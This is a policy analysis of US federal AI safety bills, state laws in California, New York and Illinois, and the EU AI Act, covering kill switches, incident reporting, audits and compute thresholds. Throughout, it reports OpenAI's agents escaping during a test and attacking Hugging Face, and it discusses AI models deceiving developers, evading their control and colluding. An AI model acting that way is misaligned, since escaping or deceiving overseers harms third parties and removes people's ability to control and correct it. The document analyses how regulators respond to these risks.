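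The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is narrower. It would require operators of the most expensive systems to report incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut the systems down. The Homeland Security Department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue in September was running at about $65 billion a year, or $178 million a day, so the maximum fines would equal about 1% and 11% of its daily revenue.

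Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) A system counts only if its operator offers it to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

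A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The government could break up companies that disobeyed, and executives could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

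The bill's weak point is its definition of the systems it would ban. According to a summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as any that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches people AGI. There is a fair case that GPT-6 Astra meets some definitions of AGI, so a strict regulator could read the bill as banning a product already on sale, while a lenient one could wait until a machine can do skilled manual work such as wiring a house.

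The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. A single bill would have had to go through up to eight House committees, so they split the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. FRONTIER contains the safety rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later "substantial modification". Developers would publish plans for managing severe risks, report accidents and submit to outside review. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the reviewers, WLRN reports, but the models would not need a licence. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also covers loss of control, listing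 a model "evading control of such developer or a user" alongside murder, extortion and theft.

### The three bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4. They are Trahan's revision of FRONTIER; the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous one.

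MONITOR is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Companies would at least be able to read the statute, whereas the administration's framework is secret. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent organisations.

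Under SAFE, the government itself would test models, using evaluators inside the companies, both before a company used a model internally and before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The government's AI testing centre could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, and could require companies to keep people overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues note that this would let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

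A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a regulator told Anthropic to stay below twice its old pace, nobody could say with confidence whether it was complying. A limit on inputs, such as the share of computing power that AI agents may use for research, would be much easier to check.

Embedded evaluators might have noticed the Hugging Face attack sooner than OpenAI did. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which should make it easier for victims to claim damages.

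The biggest problem with SAFE is the delay. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, when the next president takes office. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### The Senate talks of September

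Few people ever saw the bill that had the best chance of becoming law in 2026. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were already working on it when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning had startled some members of Congress into paying attention, and that sources thought this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Thune's involvement mattered because, as majority leader, he decides what the Senate votes on. Cruz chairs the committee that would have handled the bill.

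The senators discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty is flexible, but courts usually decide what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, so it would not let officials stop a model in advance. Cruz said the aim was to deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That is much narrower than the danger Coxon had described, in which the AI itself is the attacker.

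Gold had reported that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told them there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up the bill before the "lame duck", the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Cruz himself blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models.

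Some Democrats worried less about the stall than about Republicans pushing through a bill of their choosing before losing control of Congress (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). For supporters of regulation, a weak law can be worse than no law if it overrides stronger state laws or persuades members of Congress that they have dealt with the subject.

Anthropic gave them another reason to worry. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. By the end of November, Dario Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block models, so a senator asking what Anthropic supported could have got two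 quite different answers within seven weeks.

### Should federal law override state law?

Pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is the hardest issue to resolve. Suppose Congress gives companies 15 days to report an accident and a state gives them three. A company operating in that state would have three days if the federal law set only a minimum standard, but 15 days everywhere if it barred states from setting stricter rules.

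AI companies and the Trump administration want one set of rules for the whole country. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican quoted in WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), doubts that companies can survive with a different framework in each of 50 states. Her concern has some merit, because training a separate model for each state would be impractical. But these bills mostly require companies to publish plans, report accidents and submit to audits. A company could satisfy every state by meeting the strictest version of each requirement, unless two states made contradictory demands.

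Some Republicans oppose pre-emption. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told NPR that Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding AI companies to account while Congress "fiddled". Opposition was broad in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state laws. Amodei called a ten-year ban on state regulation "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

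Congress can also offer companies pre-emption of state laws in exchange for accepting federal regulation. Companies might accept federal audits if they no longer faced state ones, but they have much less reason to accept a federal law that only adds requirements. Supporters of regulation risk giving up working state laws for a federal agency that may be slow or badly led. Charlie Bullock of LawAI made this complaint about the Great American AI Act, which for three years would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good.

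Since then, the proposals have moved toward leaving stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On November 19, after the election, Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The change has already lost FRONTIER some Republican support, as Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it with Trahan, has not signed on to the new version.

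Delay also favours the states, because each new state law has supporters who will not want to lose it. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

### China, the calendar and committee turf

In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a slowdown. He said AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" because they could do it themselves, and that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. But the companies had been saying that none of them could slow down alone. The argument about China is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, but a weak one to incident reports or audits, which would slow development only slightly.

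President Trump said strong regulation could drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A Republican who voted for binding rules therefore risked a quarrel with him seven weeks before an election.

Lack of time before the election was another major reason. In June, while OpenAI's Sam Altman was touring Congress to promote federal rules, a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether anything could pass that year. She answered, "It's June." Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* also describes Republican populists such as Hawley, who did not want to give AI companies anything resembling a win, and Democrats who hoped for more control over the bill after the election. By the time Coxon resigned, the House had one working week left before the campaign.

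*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants a joint committee on AI, said the Senate moves like a glacier compared with the torrent of AI risks coming towards it (translated from Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*).

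### What the public wants

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". Coxon resigned and Amodei first called for a slowdown that same month, and the heavy news coverage of AI may have raised the figure somewhat. The poll also measured how people felt about the pace of AI, not whether they supported any particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a ban on superintelligence, or might only want their children's school to stop using chatbots.

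In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 82% already wanted to go slowly with AI. The lower figure now doesn't mean that people have relaxed, because the question was different. About three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety tests for advanced AI even before the recent incidents, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Congress has therefore had public support for some kind of rule for at least three years without passing one.

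People seem to care more about AI than they did before. PYMNTS reported in *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) that Democrats were already introducing more AI bills in June, under pressure from voters worried about their own communities. In NBC's exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

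That number is surprisingly high for a subject that barely featured in the 2024 election, but it combines two issues. It includes both voters who are angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills and voters who fear human extinction from AI, and they may want completely different laws. It also doesn't show how many people changed their vote, because a lifelong Democrat who voted for a Democrat partly because of AI would also be in that half.

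### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. When Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1, the party had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to their 44. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January.

A majority is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can usually block one unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Trump can then veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need votes from four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 28 to 31 Republican representatives, depending on who wins the last three House seats.

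The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

### Warnings, incidents or voters?

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill most likely came from the warnings they heard at their own hearings from Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and former OpenAI staff. They introduced it in September 2025, months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and nearly a year before the public heard about the Hugging Face attack, so neither can have prompted it. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on September 3, 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted that bill. Sanders mainly cites AI experts and company leaders. On the Senate floor in December, he called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many of them say nobody can control.

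The House bills were more a response to incidents. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to the announcement of Mythos in April, and the Great American AI Act appeared in June. In September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. The attack's influence on FRONTIER is less clear. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but most of its ideas were already in the June draft, so the attack explains the attention the bill got better than its text.

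The sponsors tend to give both reasons. Beyer cites "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Schiff's September 13 essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), begins with the week's warnings and then discusses developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He also writes that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years. He introduced MONITOR only after the incidents, which suggests that the warnings alone were not enough to make him act.

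Incidents best explain when most of the bills arrived. Warnings and public caution had both existed since 2023, but neither had led to nearly as much legislative activity as the past six months have seen. The causes can't be separated completely, because 2026 was also an election year and the year the models became far more capable.

The warnings explain more of what is in the bills. Someone who knew only that AI agents had hacked a company would probably ask for better security and a way to switch the agents off, which is roughly what Lieu and Moran proposed. Limits on how fast AI may improve, like those in the SAFE AI Act, make sense only to someone who has heard the argument about recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision also adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

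Voters better explain the politics around the bills, including Democrats' confidence and the retreat from pre-emption. They probably had little influence on the technical details.

### What could pass in 2027?

With Democrats running Congress and Trump in the White House, investigations are the most likely outcome, because a committee can demand documents and question company executives without the president's approval. Senator Ed Markey suggested there would be many subpoenas.

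Export controls may pass even sooner. After a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, Johnson and Jeffries backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Members find it easy to agree on slowing Chinese AI because of the same competition with China that has stopped them from agreeing to slow American AI.

Outside audits and incident reports look like the safety measures most likely to pass. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Trump's September accord with the companies includes outside auditors. A kill switch also has Republican supporters, including Moran, Senator John Kennedy and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee handling FRONTIER.

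It is harder to predict whether Congress will grant a general power to block models. Trump dislikes regulation, but his administration has already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so it evidently doesn't object to the power itself. Democrats may hesitate to give more of that power to a Commerce Department they don't trust. Trump would probably also want some pre-emption in return for signing any of this, and Democrats have less reason to offer it than they did in June. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers subjects such as child safety and electricity prices. He added that doing so could make it hard to convince their own voters that the law addresses all their concerns.

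A permanent ban on superintelligence has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January anyway. Lieu hopes to pass the kill switch bill before then, which leaves him about four weeks.

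## Which laws already bind the developers?

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. These laws apply to a developer mainly because of the computing power it uses for training, so the same rules could cover a model well below human level or well above it. All four laws cover loss of control in some form.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, top tier |
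|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Training above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and a yearly outside audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks; test and secure the model |
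| Deadline for reporting accidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cyber breach |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
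| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Can officials pull a dangerous model? | No | No | No | Yes |

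### Three states with nearly the same law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and legislators cited the report in the text of SB 53.

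*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, passed $500 million the year before. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. The rules on internal use matter because AI that speeds up AI research will mostly do so before the public can use it.

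The company must then follow its own framework. That makes promises like those companies made in Seoul in 2024 enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will never release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, and another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures". If both release such a model, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

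In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model didn't need those safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. She wrote in her memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She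 signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

The New York State Legislature's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53 but improves on it in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, can write further rules and consider new reporting duties without going back to the legislature. Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The form covers ownership and contact details, not whether the model is safe, so registration is not a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

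Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which had sponsors from both parties and passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

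The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a good audit and still release a dangerous model. But the audit should make it much harder to ignore a strong framework, because someone outside the company will have read the unredacted documents. The Daily Herald reports that concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

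Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). A developer that wants to sell nationwide can hardly avoid them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together set a national standard in practice.

The revenue threshold could exempt a company that trains very large models before it sells anything. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Such a company could train a model with ten times the threshold amount of compute and still not count as a large developer. It would have to report critical incidents, but it could not be fined for failing to do so, because all three states reserve their fines for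 large developers. The first version of New York's law might well have covered it, because that version defined large developers by the computing power they used. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that test with the one based on revenue.

The fines are small even for companies that do count. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt a company more than the fine, but somebody has to notice the violation first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose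 jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical incidents.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to one of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

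- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The third item is loss of control, a term California's legislators also used when listing the dangers that led them to act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, count SB 53 among several recent legal texts that address it. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the model is, so it would cover an unintelligent agent that escaped and wrecked a power grid, but might not cover a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted.

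The words "single incident" also leave out the danger of gradually losing control to AI. Companies and ministries might hand over one decision after another until nobody could take them back, without any one event killing 50 people.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, but no customer was involved, so the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.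 OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out without deceiving anyone.

The agents' behaviour was alarming, but the best-known case of AI agents escaping their developer may not have been a reportable incident under a law that legislators wrote partly to deal with loss of control. A prosecutor might disagree. New York's law defines a reportable incident the same way, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped.

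The EU's term, "systemic risk", is much broader. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* explains that the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and must significantly affect the European market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a model that spread discrimination across a continent could pose a systemic risk without injuring anybody.

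The EU law defines a "general-purpose AI" model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, which is not the same as artificial general intelligence. The Commission's guidelines put the usual threshold at 10^23 training operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, released in 2020. The law defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so it compares models with other AI rather than with people.

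### How general-purpose models got into the EU's law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few uses and requiring checks on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring. A model that could both write poems and rank job applicants didn't fit into any category.

The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, was already lobbying to close this gap in 2021. Member states' governments discussed it too, and the joint position they adopted on December 6, 2022 included general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, so neither its popularity nor the pause letter can have given them the idea.

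In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote a reply to the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but accepted its core message, and they promised rules for very powerful AI. The same month Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the pause letter for neglecting present harms, joined more than 50 other experts and organisations in asking the EU to cover general-purpose models. The two camps disagreed about which harm mattered most, but both wanted the law to cover these models.

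Companies resisted strict rules in the EU's AI Act. Time reported that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company might have to leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, then took it back. The strongest resistance came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should only have to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied for lighter rules, and their governments hoped they would become European rivals to OpenAI.

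Under the compromise the negotiators reached on December 8, 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and respect copyright, but only the developers of the most advanced models would have to manage systemic risk. In 2024 the European Commission still thought a "handful of companies" made such models (*General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*).

The law's part on systemic risk reflects the public warnings. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, read out the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament. *Recital 110* of the final law, which explains systemic risk, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the exact words of the Bletchley Declaration that governments had signed five weeks before the deal on the law. The recital also lists models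 that copy themselves or train other models. Concern about bias or copyright alone would have given little reason to include such models, though the recital also mentions bias and disinformation.

ChatGPT and lobbying by several very different groups therefore mostly explain why the EU regulates general-purpose models at all. The warnings better explain why it has stricter rules for the most advanced models, and what those rules cover. A recital guides how courts read a law but creates no duties by itself, so the practical details had to be set out elsewhere.

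### What the Code of Practice adds

The law itself gives developers of the most advanced models only a few duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them: evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; track, report and deal with serious incidents; and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 contains the detail. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, chaired one of the groups that wrote its safety chapter.

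A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) follows a fixed procedure:

1. It writes a framework that sets out tiers of risk, which of them it considers acceptable, and what precautions it will take as a model reaches each one.
2. It finalises the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the European market and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
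3. It identifies the model's systemic risks, imagines how each could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the list must always include four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR (2025), in an example safety framework drawn mainly from the Code, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to how researchers use the term, and it does not require that 50 people be killed or injured first.

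The Code also requires developers to give timelines, which is very unusual in a legal document. For each risk it has divided into tiers, a developer must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, can use surveys and combined forecasts, and must explain its assumptions. These forecasts are of dangerous abilities, not AGI, but if one tier were "can do the work of an AI researcher", the developer's estimate would be much like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but made by people who can see the unreleased models.

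A signatory chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, as a developer does in California. Unlike California, the Commission gets the full documents and can object. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the procedure as an improvement on companies' existing practice, partly because companies must consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

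Most of the leading developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Signing the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

Developers in Europe also have shorter deadlines for reporting some incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days when a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face attack fits that second category much better than anything in SB 53, except that OpenAI had not released the model. A company that kept its best system for its own research and never offered it in Europe would probably avoid most of the EU's rules, but California's rules on internal use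 would still apply.

### Counting operations

The rule of thumb for training compute (6 × adjustable numbers × word fragments) uses a six because each adjustable number takes part in about six operations per fragment. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four happen while the software works out how to adjust that number.

Take a model with 400 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion fragments of text:

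6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of the American one. The developer would have to assess the model for loss of control in Europe but wouldn't count as a frontier developer in California. Training the model on 42 trillion fragments would take more than 10^26 operations, and both sets of rules would then apply. Later training counts too, so the original model would cross the American threshold if the developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

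At the recent rate of growth in training compute, the factor of ten between the thresholds is worth about a year and a half.

Compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind the R1 system that alarmed investors in January 2025, competed with some of the best models in the world. It has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment, and it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

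Better training methods make any fixed threshold less useful every year. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, so a developer could build an equally dangerous one while staying far below the American threshold. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer, which can greatly improve its results on hard problems.

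Lawmakers use compute anyway because the alternatives are harder to administer. When California's Department of Technology reviews the threshold, SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can know before training that they will be covered, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does fairly well on all three. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that training takes so much planning that developers should know in advance when they will pass the EU's threshold. A model's abilities are harder to use as a threshold because nobody can test them before the model is trained, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation might not test them thoroughly afterwards.

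The threshold also excludes universities and small firms, which can't afford 10^26 operations. It is a reasonably good way to choose which developers officials should examine, as long as nobody treats it as a finding that those developers' models are dangerous or that everyone else's are safe.

The EU comes closer to using it that way. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has the relevant capabilities. The developer can contest this by showing that the model lacks them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is as capable or has as much impact as those above it, and must update the threshold when the technology changes. The American states set the number in statute.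 California's department must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

### What the Commission can do now

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish developers for ignoring them until August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards, and have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue.

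The Commission's power to withdraw a model is the closest any of these laws comes to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. But a developer doesn't need permission to release a model, and the Commission can act afterwards if something is wrong.

The Commission intends to use these powers sparingly, keeping fines and orders for cases where talks fail. The AI Office had already spent a year discussing companies' risk assessments with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the Commission told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that officials are still learning about, but it makes the regulator hard to judge from outside. If a company improves a weak safety test after a call from the AI Office, the public may never hear about it, so the number of fines will be a bad measure of the law's effect.

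A more basic worry is whether the EU AI Office will have enough people who know how to test the models it can demand access to. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

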